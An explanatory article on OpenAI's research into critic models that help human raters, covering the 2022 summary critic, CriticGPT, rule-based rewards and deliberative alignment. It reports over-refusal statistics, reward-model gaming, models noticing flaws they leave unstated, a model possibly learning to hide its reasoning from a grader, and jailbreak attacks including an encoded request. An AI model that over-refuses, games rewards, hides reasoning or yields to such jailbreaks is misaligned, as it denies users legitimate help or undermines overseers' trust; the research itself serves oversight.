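# OpenAI's Research on AI Critics That Help Human Raters

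## Why human raters need help, and OpenAI's first critic model (2022)

Since 2022, OpenAI has trained language models called critics to point out flaws in other models' answers. Critics write for raters, the people OpenAI pays to judge or compare model answers, whose judgements guide later training. The first critic worked on summaries, and CriticGPT, which followed in 2024, worked on computer code. OpenAI saw critics as a step towards an AI system that could itself do alignment research, which is research on getting AI systems to behave as people intend. This work therefore raises the question of whether AI judgement adds to human judgement or replaces it.

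### How ratings become behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that raters prefer. Raters first compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks by giving each answer a score. Training adjusts the scores so that 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is answer A's score minus answer B's, is as close as possible to the probability that a rater prefers A. Finally, the language model writes answers in bulk, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. Raters see few or none of these answers, so their judgement affects this stage only through the reward model's scores.

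Using a reward model saves labour. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the first critic, points out that a rater typically spends several minutes on a comparison that yields a single bit of information. But the reward model also passes on the raters' mistakes. Suppose a rater prefers a summary that reads well, without noticing that it gets a date wrong. The reward model learns to score such summaries highly, and the language model learns to write more of them.

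Raters' blind spots do more harm than occasional carelessness, because random slips cancel out over enough ratings and blind spots don't. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), which announced the critic, gives the examples of a bug in a codebase and a factual error in a long essay. If raters regularly overlook such flaws, training favours answers that look good but are wrong. More training can make this worse. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) cites a 2023 measurement by Gao and colleagues in which the reward model's score kept rising while the true quality of the answers peaked and then fell.

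Scalable oversight means methods that help people judge AI output correctly when it is too hard, or there is too much of it, to check unaided. Critics are one such method, and they rest on the assumption that checking a criticism is easier than finding one. For example, finding a bug in a thousand lines of code takes a long time, but confirming it is much faster once somebody has pointed out the line. Computer scientists draw a similar distinction between problems whose solutions are quick to check and problems whose solutions are quick to find, and most believe the first group is larger.

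If the assumption holds, a rater who can only recognise valid criticisms can still pick out a good answer, because it is the one that nobody can validly criticise. This demands a lot of the critic, which must find a flaw whenever there is one. The assumption also fails in some cases. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change, where a criticism may depend on hard economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the climate.

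In recursive reward modelling, people train a helper on a task they can judge, use its help to judge a harder task, and train the next helper on those assisted judgements. For critics, the next helper would be a model that criticises critiques.

### The summary critic

Saunders and colleagues gave the model the modest task of summarising what a short story, Wikipedia article or news item said on one topic. Raters wrote more than 6,000 such questions and summaries on more than 2,000 passages, then did several related jobs by hand. The researchers trained a single language model to imitate the raters at all of these jobs.

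One of their examples shows the sequence. The passage is a child's account of a quiet king who does everything himself instead of giving orders, and it ends with thanks to "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The question is where the story is set.

- **Answer:** a medieval kingdom, with the king as the main character.
- **Is the answer flawed?** Yes.
- **Critique:** the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.
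- **Revision:** a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft.

The model also learned to predict whether a rater would find a given critique valid and helpful. The researchers used the probability it gave to "yes" as a score for how useful the critique was, and they scored how likely an answer was to be flawed in the same way.

OpenAI used one model for everything so that whatever it had learned about a text would be available for both writing the summary and critiquing it. Using one model also meant that a missing critique couldn't be explained by the critic being a weaker model than the writer.

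The critic learned by imitating human critiques, without reinforcement learning, so the researchers acknowledged that it was unlikely to write a critique that no rater would have written. In principle it could match a rater's usual critiques every time, but people judged its critiques helpful substantially less often than those written by humans. Larger models did better than smaller ones, even when they had to criticise their own, better summaries. They could also use their critiques to improve their summaries, which small models could not.

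### What the critiques did for raters

The main experiment asked raters to list every flaw they could find in a summary. The model wrote some of the summaries, a person wrote others honestly, and the same person wrote a third set with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to spot. Half of the raters worked alone. The other half saw up to eight of the model's critiques, the most promising first, and could adopt any with a click and edit it. For each question, six raters each took a different combination of summary type and access to critiques, and none of them had seen the passage before.

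Raters with help listed about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without help, and gave those summaries an average mark of 4.9 out of 7, down from 5.6.

Listing more flaws and giving lower marks is not necessarily an improvement, because a rater who trusts the critic too much would do the same. Nobody had an answer key for the summaries, and raters agreed with one another only about 75% of the time when they compared answers or critiques. The deliberately misleading summaries helped with this problem because their writers knew which flaws they had hidden. The writers checked whether each rater had found the hidden flaw and judged whether the other criticisms were valid.

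| Misleading summaries | Without help | With eight critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per answer | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

On the planted flaws, recall (the share of real flaws that somebody finds) rose from 27% to 45%. The paper describes this as 50% more often, but the increase is two-thirds. The two recall figures each have a standard error of about five points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) hardly changed.

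Steady precision is a good result, because complaining about everything would easily raise recall but make precision collapse. Even at steady precision, more reports mean more false ones, and the figures in the table imply that false criticisms rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per answer. Whether the additional valid criticisms justify the additional false ones depends on how a false criticism affects the rating afterwards. Much of the gain also came from minor points, most often omissions from the summary, although raters found more major and critical flaws too.

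The experiment used an easy task, which limits how far its results apply. A person can evaluate one of these summaries in about ten minutes, while scalable oversight is meant for work that takes people longer to evaluate or that they perhaps can't evaluate at all. Critiques might help more on a harder task because raters would have more need of them. Just as plausibly, they might help less because raters would be worse at telling good critiques from bad ones. The experiment can't show which of these is right.

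The other limit gets less attention but seems more serious. The paper shows that a critic helps people notice flaws, but not that training on their ratings produces a better model. RLHF uses comparisons between answers, not lists of flaws. The researchers had first tried to help raters with comparisons, measuring accuracy against the pooled verdict of five unassisted people. Critiques by humans produced a statistically significant improvement, while critiques by the model produced a small one that wasn't significant. The researchers dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling, and they didn't go on to train a summariser on the assisted ratings.

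### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A critic can help raters only with the flaws it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities of the same model: writing an answer (generation), judging whether an answer is flawed (discrimination), and writing a critique that a person accepts. They called the differences between these abilities generator-discriminator-critique gaps.

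To compare generation, discrimination and critique on one scale, the researchers used best-of-2 sampling, in which the model writes two answers to the same question. For generation, they chose one without evaluating either. For discrimination, they kept the answer that the model scored as less likely to be flawed. For critique, the model criticised both answers, a person judged how valid and severe each criticism was, and the researchers used those judgments to choose the better answer. They then measured the quality of the answers they had kept.

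Let Δ be the difference in quality between the two answers, and q the chance of picking the better one. The average gain over choosing at random is the average of |Δ| × (q − ½). *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives this formula for the same best-of-two measure, which is still in use. If two summaries differ by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, a discriminator that is right 80% of the time gains 0.12, and critiques that lead to the right choice 65% of the time gain 0.06. The gap between discrimination and critique is therefore 0.06. This gap can shrink just because the two answers have become closer in quality, with no change in the critic.

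A positive gap suggests that the model picks up signs of a flaw that its critiques leave out. The researchers write that models may "know about" problems that they do not articulate. This matters for oversight because the rater sees only the critique, so a summary that the model would class as flawed could get past the rater without any warning. The researchers also raise a more mundane explanation, which is that the discriminator may recognise the style of a careless writer and guess that the answer has something wrong with it. In that case, there is no particular flaw to state.

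The gap was positive for summaries and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must assign true or false to variables so that every clause in a list holds. A 3-SAT critique has to name a clause that fails. The gap was negative for adding six-digit numbers, where a critique names a wrong digit and its correct value, and for RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions on reading passages.

The researchers suspect that the negative gaps come from how they measured them. Before a critique counts, a person (for the summaries) or a program (for the puzzles) checks it against the truth, so the model can offer a guess and have it discarded if it is wrong. The discriminator's answers get no such check. The researchers did not test this explanation. If it is right, the negative gaps are little evidence about unstated flaws, but they do illustrate the value of a reliable check on the critic's claims.

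For summaries, the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. This was discouraging because it gave no reason to expect that making models bigger would be enough to close it.

In 2022, the researchers also tested critiques without a human reader. They had the model choose between an honest and a misleading summary according to how helpful it predicted its own best critique of each would be. Having more critiques to choose from improved the results, but they levelled off below what the model achieved by scoring whether each summary was flawed, without using critiques.

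### Can newer models criticise their own answers?

When the summaries were model-written, the critic was criticising its own work, and OpenAI noted that critiques can help raters only if models are able to do this. Newer models are far more capable, and there are now measurements on harder tasks.

Some evidence supports the assumption that checking is easier than doing. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems as correct or incorrect. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written the solutions. Each model then judged its own steps, and all three judged a larger share accurately than they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would score the same on both, so these models must have rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones. Weaker models in the study, however, approved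 nearly everything.

Models are nonetheless weak at catching their own errors. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems and measured how much more often an answer was right if a checking model had accepted it. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the checker came from a different family of models. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Part of the reason may be that newer models already check themselves while they work, so a second check adds little. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers by Qwen3 models and in 1–2% of those by older ones.

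That doesn't show whether a model is lenient towards wrong answers in general or towards its own in particular. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. All six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, after correcting for each model's overall leniency. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) reports a similar weakness in most of the stronger critics on reasoning about sound recordings. So using a single network in 2022 gave the critic the writer's knowledge, but probably also its blind spots.

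When AI agents check their own software work, recall is again weaker than precision. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. The agents almost always checked their first complete solution, mostly by running tests or inspecting files rather than writing a critique. On average, they caught 61% of the wrong solutions, and 93% of the errors they reported were real. The figures were 50% and 87% for GPT-5.5, and 58% and 85% for Claude Opus 4.8.

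The smallest model in the group scored higher than either on both measures, but 88% of its first solutions were wrong. With so many failures, a report of an error is nearly always right, and the failures are presumably easier to spot. A person would want to know how far to trust a solution that passes the check. GPT-5.5's first solutions were right 49% of the time, and those that passed its own check were right 64% of the time.

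Omissions may be especially hard to catch. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and had language models review them. The models noticed a wrongly included item six to seven times as often as a missing one. They answered without reasoning first, though, and reasoning helped a good deal in some of the paper's other tests.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models to check solutions made even small models much more accurate judges of their own and other models' solutions. The 2022 critic had only learned to imitate what raters wrote, so its weaknesses are not a fixed limit on what critics can do.

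Recent reasoning models show a similar gap between detecting an error and stating it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the written reasoning of open models and let them continue. On school-level word problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models carried the mistake through to the end of their reasoning, with no visible sign that they had registered it, but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the mistake openly in fewer than 6%.

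The models rarely recovered this way from their own mistakes. The smallest of the three reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on 17.5% of the unaltered problems, and then gave the right final answer on only 1.9%. At least for these models, a good score on inserted mistakes seems to be weak evidence of how well they handle natural ones.

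## CriticGPT, a critic trained on planted bugs (2024)

The 2022 critic learned to critique summaries by imitating raters. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) instead used RLHF to train a critic, CriticGPT, to review Python code that ChatGPT had written. They built it from GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Given a request and an answer, CriticGPT quotes parts of the answer and comments on each.

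The researchers belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company disbanded shortly before the paper appeared. They chose to study code partly because people can judge more objectively whether a reported bug is real, and partly because they expected an AI system doing alignment research to write a lot of code.

### Planting the bugs

Critics are meant to help raters find bugs they would otherwise miss, but missed bugs also make it hard to train a critic with RLHF. Raters have to choose the best of several critiques, and a rater who can't find the bugs in a program can't tell which critique missed one. Many real answers also contain no serious bug, so comparing critiques of them teaches the critic little. McAleese and colleagues addressed both problems by having raters insert the bugs themselves.

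Raters took code written by ChatGPT, inserted a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. In one example, the original code, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, correctly returns a list of n separate empty lists. The altered version, `[[]] * n`, looks equivalent but repeats a single list n times, so a change to one entry appears in all of them.

To keep the bugs difficult, the researchers gave raters access to a critic and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the researchers to find.

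The same rater then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one that was the rater's own description of the bug. The rater scored each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, whether it contained trivial complaints or hallucinated bugs (problems that don't exist), and how good it was overall. The rest of the training followed the usual RLHF steps, with a reward model trained to predict the overall rankings.

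The known bug gave raters something definite to check. They agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned it than about whether the critique was thorough or contained a hallucinated bug. When the researchers trained critics only on comparisons of unaltered code, the critics did much worse on both planted bugs and natural errors, at least when GPT-4 judged the critiques instead of human raters. The researchers suspect that raters' disagreements about unaltered code produced a worse reward model.

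A drawback of planting bugs is that people don't make the same mistakes as language models. After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT tended to leave out of its critiques the kinds of errors that raters had rarely planted.

The researchers also trained separate detector models to tell altered code from unaltered code, partly to make sure that the planted bugs left no obvious traces. Small models did poorly at this. In the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A detector's output is therefore an unreliable measure of what a critic could find, which complicates the 2022 comparison between detecting a flaw and stating it. The researchers left this question to later work.

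### Choosing among 28 critiques

Reinforcement learning raised the critic's precision on natural errors but lowered its recall, and its critiques could be less thorough than those of ordinary ChatGPT. To counter this, the researchers used a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which makes the critic look for more problems and uses the reward model to filter out poor critiques.

The procedure forces the critic to start by quoting part of the answer, so that it has to comment on something. It generates four versions of this first comment, and the reward model picks the best two. The critic then continues each of those in four ways, again starting with a forced quotation, and the reward model again picks the best two. Four rounds produce 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The procedure finally selects the critique with the highest value of

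reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlighted problems.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one critique scores 2.0 and highlights two problems, while another scores 1.6 and highlights five. With a length modifier of 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 2.1, so the shorter critique ranks higher. Raising the modifier to 0.2 changes the totals to 2.4 and 2.6, which puts the longer one ahead.

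The modifier lets OpenAI trade precision for recall without retraining the critic. The researchers tried four settings, which gave an average of two to five highlighted problems, and used the one that gave four for most of their results. They don't know which setting is best for RLHF. Finding out would take a separate round of rating and training for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

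### What CriticGPT found

One request in the paper is for a function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code tested whether the file's full path started with the text "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted that line and called the test insecure: "Users could exploit this with symlinks or by naming directories similarly." CriticGPT was right, because a file in a folder called "/safedir_private" would pass the test, and so would a symlink, a shortcut inside the safe folder that leads to a file elsewhere.

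CriticGPT recommended a Python function, `commonpath`, that compares whole folder names. This fixes the problem with similar names but not the one with symlinks, which the function doesn't follow. The critique also listed opening files only for reading as a problem, although the request never mentioned writing. The researchers acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the severity of its other points. A rater who reads such a critique still has to separate the serious bug from the less serious points.

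The researchers tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on natural errors that a rater had already caught in ChatGPT's code. Raters judged the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. On planted bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The preferences on natural errors were weaker:

| Comparison on natural errors | How often raters preferred the former |
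|---|---|
| CriticGPT or an unassisted rater | 62.8% |
| A rater with CriticGPT or an unassisted rater | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT | 62.7% |

Neither set of bugs is a representative sample of ChatGPT's mistakes. The natural errors favour people, because a person had already found every one of them. The planted bugs resemble CriticGPT's training data and were harder for people to spot. CriticGPT's advantage across all natural errors, including those nobody has noticed, is unknown.

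The people in this comparison reported a median of five years' experience with Python, typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique, and could run the code and consult reference manuals. The researchers attributed the raters' weaker results mainly to writing fewer comments, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. They present these raters as typical of the people who rated ChatGPT's answers, not as the best reviewers available.

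Training a critic specifically for this job also saved a lot of computing power. By a rough extrapolation, ordinary ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining computation to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT did even without the search. Pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text.

CriticGPT also found problems outside code. The researchers ran it, without the search, on many ChatGPT training answers that a rater had marked "flawless", most of which were not code. Whenever it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

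The fourfold difference overstates how much the critiques helped reviewers notice problems. The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were presumably worse than average. Some reviewers may also have believed false criticisms. Nobody could rule this out, because these answers had no known errors to check against. In the other 76% of flagged cases, the critique didn't substantially change the rating.

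### Rater and critic together

The researchers tested rater and critic as a team by pre-filling the rater's form with CriticGPT's comments. The rater could keep, edit or delete these comments and add others. Raters often left comments unchanged or deleted them. They added new ones less often.

Raters working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than raters alone, but not more thorough than CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer hallucinated bugs than CriticGPT and more than raters alone. Lowering CriticGPT's length modifier also reduces its false reports, but makes it miss more real bugs. The team's advantage was a better trade-off between thoroughness and false reports. On natural errors, the team made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT did at the same level of thoroughness.

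So the raters seem to have contributed mainly by deleting bad comments, which is useful but a smaller role than finding bugs the critic had missed. The measured rate of hallucinated bugs may also be too low, because the judges came from the same pool as the raters who wrote the critiques, and a false bug report that convinces one rater could well convince another.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced CriticGPT, put the team result first, reporting that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This is the 60.4% in the table, which is how often another rater preferred an assisted rater's critique to an unassisted rater's. The figure doesn't show that adding a person improves on the critic. CriticGPT alone scored 62.8% against the same unassisted raters, and the difference is within the margin of error.

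### Do human-AI teams beat the AI alone?

Teams of people and AI have fallen short of the AI on many other tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

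The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The team beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. People made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule it. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. CriticGPT outperformed its raters, and teams of raters and CriticGPT did not surpass it on thoroughness, which fits this pattern.

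More capable models have not changed this. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to gather 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. OpenAI's 60% figure also doesn't include a comparison with the AI alone.

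*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) offers a closer parallel to the pre-filled critiques. In this experiment with 29 developers, some received a ChatGPT review they could use as a starting point. They accepted most of the problems it listed, but the only significant increase was in the number of low-severity problems they found. The experiment was small, and a trained critic might have done better than the ordinary ChatGPT it used.

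Some results before CriticGPT were more hopeful. In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who discussed difficult questions with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that participants did well by answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. This strategy stops working once the model knows everything the person knows.

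Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people, on subjects few of them would know, such as contract law and medicine. Each person answered four questions, and the model's initial answer was right on three. After talking to the model, participants were right 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have reached by accepting its initial answers.

People can still improve accuracy by judging the cases where an AI is least confident. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. An AI fact-checker correctly judged whether a sentence was accurate 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unassisted raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the raters.

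Leaving only those 280 sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing them the AI's search results and quotations from its sources raised it to 91.3%. But when assisted raters judged all the sentences, they were no more accurate than the AI.

Raters' accuracy also depended on the kind of help they got. On the low-confidence sentences, showing raters the AI's verdict and reasoning made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. Search results and quotations improved accuracy when the AI was right and didn't measurably reduce it when the AI was wrong. A critique is closer to a verdict with reasoning than to plain evidence, so a wrong critique may also make raters less accurate.

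The 91.3% is probably somewhat too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used for the test, and people from earlier rounds could take part in the final one. Practice clearly helped, as individual raters without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% in a later round. In that round, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

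Even so, dividing the cases between a person and an AI looks more promising than having them work on every case together. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, teams that split the work also did better, although that comparison can't show that the split was the reason. CriticGPT's check of "flawless" answers divided cases this way, since people reviewed only the answers it flagged. That check may be a better model for using critics than the pre-filled form.

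### Short code and untested training

The code in these tests was usually short. CriticGPT saw a single block of it, couldn't look at other files, and commented on errors it could point to in one place. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many parts of a program.

AI reviewers now work on whole software projects. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a naturally occurring bug that people had confirmed. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. It also found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after accepting the change, which suggests that AI reviewers can catch real errors that human review misses.

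The reviewers did worse on large changes, bugs that required knowledge of other parts of the project, and a company's private code. Yang and colleagues measured recall but not false reports, so their results don't show whether hallucinated bugs have become less of a problem.

A more basic gap is that McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether CriticGPT leads to better models, because doing so would have been expensive. They assumed that raters who catch more bugs give ratings that train a better model. They acknowledge that critics might remove some of the raters' biases but introduce others, which training could then reinforce. OpenAI nevertheless announced that it had begun working to add such critics to its rating process.

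The researchers did test whether critiques help raters choose the better of two answers, which is one step between better critiques and better models. They collected pairs of solutions to hard programming-contest problems, with one solution in each pair that passed the tests and one that failed. Raters had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code, and critiques made no significant difference.

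This was a hard test because the researchers had generated many solutions to find pairs that people would struggle to tell apart, but only one critique per solution, using an early critic without the search. A stronger critic might have helped, although the 2022 critic hadn't significantly improved comparisons either.

*RLTHF* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect on training. Its researchers trained models on AI ratings together with human ratings for a targeted 6–7% of the data. On both a conversation dataset and a summarisation dataset, another language model judged these models better than those trained entirely on human ratings, and judged those better than models trained entirely on AI ratings. The experiment supports dividing rating work between people and AI, but it didn't test ratings that people make with a critic's help.

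## AI graders that replace the rater, and code reviewers that assist people

CriticGPT's comments went to a rater, who could delete the bad ones. OpenAI also trains models with graders, which score answers during training with no person in between. A grader's mistake goes directly into the reward, so training pushes the model towards whatever the grader wrongly scored highly, whereas a critic's mistake wastes a rater's time and may mislead them. But graders are cheap, and developers can change what they reward by editing text. OpenAI has used graders in safety training, which teaches a model which requests to refuse and how.

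### Rewards from written rules

When safety instructions leave gaps, human raters fill them with their own preferences, according to *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). In one OpenAI experiment on requests about self-harm, some raters favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Fixing such a problem or changing the policy often means collecting new ratings.

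The alternative starts with a written policy on which requests the model should answer, which it should refuse briefly, and which, such as requests for self-harm methods, it should decline with sympathy. Mu and colleagues split their description of a good answer into true-or-false statements called propositions, such as "the answer contains a short apology." A grader then estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The researchers found that language models judge these narrow propositions more accurately than they rate an answer against a whole policy.

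If φᵢ is the grader's probability for proposition i, and wᵢ is the weight of that proposition, then

total reward = reward-model score + Σ wᵢφᵢ.

The reward model in this formula comes from ordinary RLHF, with raters who ranked answers only by how helpful they were.

Suppose a user asks for malware and the model replies, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that. That request is reprehensible." The table compares this reply with a polite refusal and an answer that supplies the malware. The numbers are invented, and the weights are in brackets.

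| Answer | Apologises (0.5) | Refuses (1) | Judgmental (−1) | Complies (−3) | Weighted sum | Reward model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.35 | 0.8 | 2.15 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 1.55 |
| Malware | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −3.00 | 1.2 | −1.80 |

The reward model alone would rank the malware first, but the weighted sum reverses the order. The real system used 18 to 23 such numbers for each type of response, and some of these numbers combined several propositions.

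To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, the four were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. The rules determine which answer in each pair is better. The fitting procedure then minimises the average of max(0, 1 + worse answer's total − better answer's total), a penalty that is zero when the better answer leads by at least 1. In the table, the polite refusal leads the judgmental one by only 0.6. That leaves a penalty of 0.4, so fitting would count judgmental language more heavily. Because there are so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

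People still write the policy and the rules. The researchers also labelled 518 answers by hand and used them to tune the grader's instructions. The largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly on average, and the smallest 43.8%, so the method depends on a capable grader. Raters still influence the reward through the helpfulness score, but they no longer judge whether individual answers are safe.

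### Were the rules better than the raters?

Mu and colleagues compared three models: one trained with the rules, one trained on people's safety ratings, and one trained only for general helpfulness. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. The test had 70 requests that the models should refuse and 283 that they should answer. Refusing one of the 283 is an over-refusal.

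| Source of safety training | Safe answers | Answers without over-refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a grader | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |
| Ratings by people | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Neither | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, 2ab/(a + b). The rules have the best F1, but human ratings produced the safest model. They also did so in a larger test of 790 unsafe requests from real conversations. An outside classifier called Llama Guard judged 98.8% of answers safe after training on human ratings, 95.2% after training with the rules, and 85.7% with neither.

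F1 gives a percentage point of safety about the same value as a percentage point of helpfulness. On F1, the model with no safety training scores higher than the one that never gave an unsafe answer, which is an odd result for a safety test. Whether the rules are better depends on how harmful the remaining unsafe answers are, which F1 doesn't measure.

The raters were also not wholly to blame for the over-refusals. They had months of experience with similar prompts, but only a third of their data on safe requests included a badly rated refusal, so the reward model saw about three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The first model trained on it refused every safe request in the test. The researchers then added a poorly rated refusal to the data for every safe request and trained again. The 84.7% comes from this corrected version. The imbalance clearly caused the worst of the problem and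 may explain some of what remained.

So the experiment partly compares two ways of using judgements in training. The raters' judgements were used to train a reward model, which learned something unintended. The grader scored each new answer directly, so it could penalise an over-refusal whenever one appeared.

The researchers also combined the two sources by adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety ratings. A smaller model's share of answers without over-refusal rose from 75% to 92%, while its share of safe answers fell from 99% to 96%. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* recommends considering such combinations, because moving safety checks from people to AI can reduce human oversight and amplify a grader's biases. OpenAI had nonetheless used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4. They suit behaviour that people can describe in explicit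 rules, and are harder to apply to qualities such as how good an essay is.

### Teaching the model the specification

With rule-based rewards, the grader has the policy, but the model in training has to infer it from the scores. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text itself. OpenAI developed this method for its o-series, reasoning models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the training as follows:

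1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each safety-related prompt, the model receives the relevant part of the specification and writes its reasoning and an answer.
3. A grader that also has the specification filters out poor examples.
4. OpenAI removes the specification from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so it learns to recall the rules and reason about them unaided.
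5. In reinforcement learning, the grader scores the model's new answers against the specification.

People write the specification, but they don't label any of the reasoning or answers.

BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, explains that the grader can read the reasoning when it filters examples but gets only the prompt and the final answer during reinforcement learning. This is because a model penalised for bad thoughts might learn to hide them and still act badly.

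In one of OpenAI's examples, a user encodes a request for an untraceable way to take payments and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The o1 model decodes the request in its reasoning, recognises that the user wants to avoid the police, recalls the policy on helping with wrongdoing, and refuses.

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. None of the others resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules) as well as o1 while over-refusing as rarely. But o1 had also been through OpenAI's new training in reasoning, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from learning the specification.

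### How deep does the training go?

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), who are outside OpenAI, later tested the method on smaller open models in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. They trained the models on safety reasoning written by stronger models, then attacked them with a program that keeps rewording a harmful request to get the model to comply. The attack succeeded 68% of the time against a model with one billion parameters, compared with 88% after ordinary instruction tuning. For a model with seven billion parameters, it succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 68% after ordinary instruction tuning.

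The trained models kept some of the unsafe behaviour of the original model before safety training. For many of the prompts that produced an unsafe answer, most of the model's other attempts were safe, so it could evidently answer safely but didn't do so reliably. When a model gave an unsafe answer, its internal state was also closer to the original model's. Pathmanathan and Huang used this to pick, from eight answers, the one whose internal state was least similar to the original model's, which reduced successful attacks by about 28% to 35% on three sets of harmful prompts.

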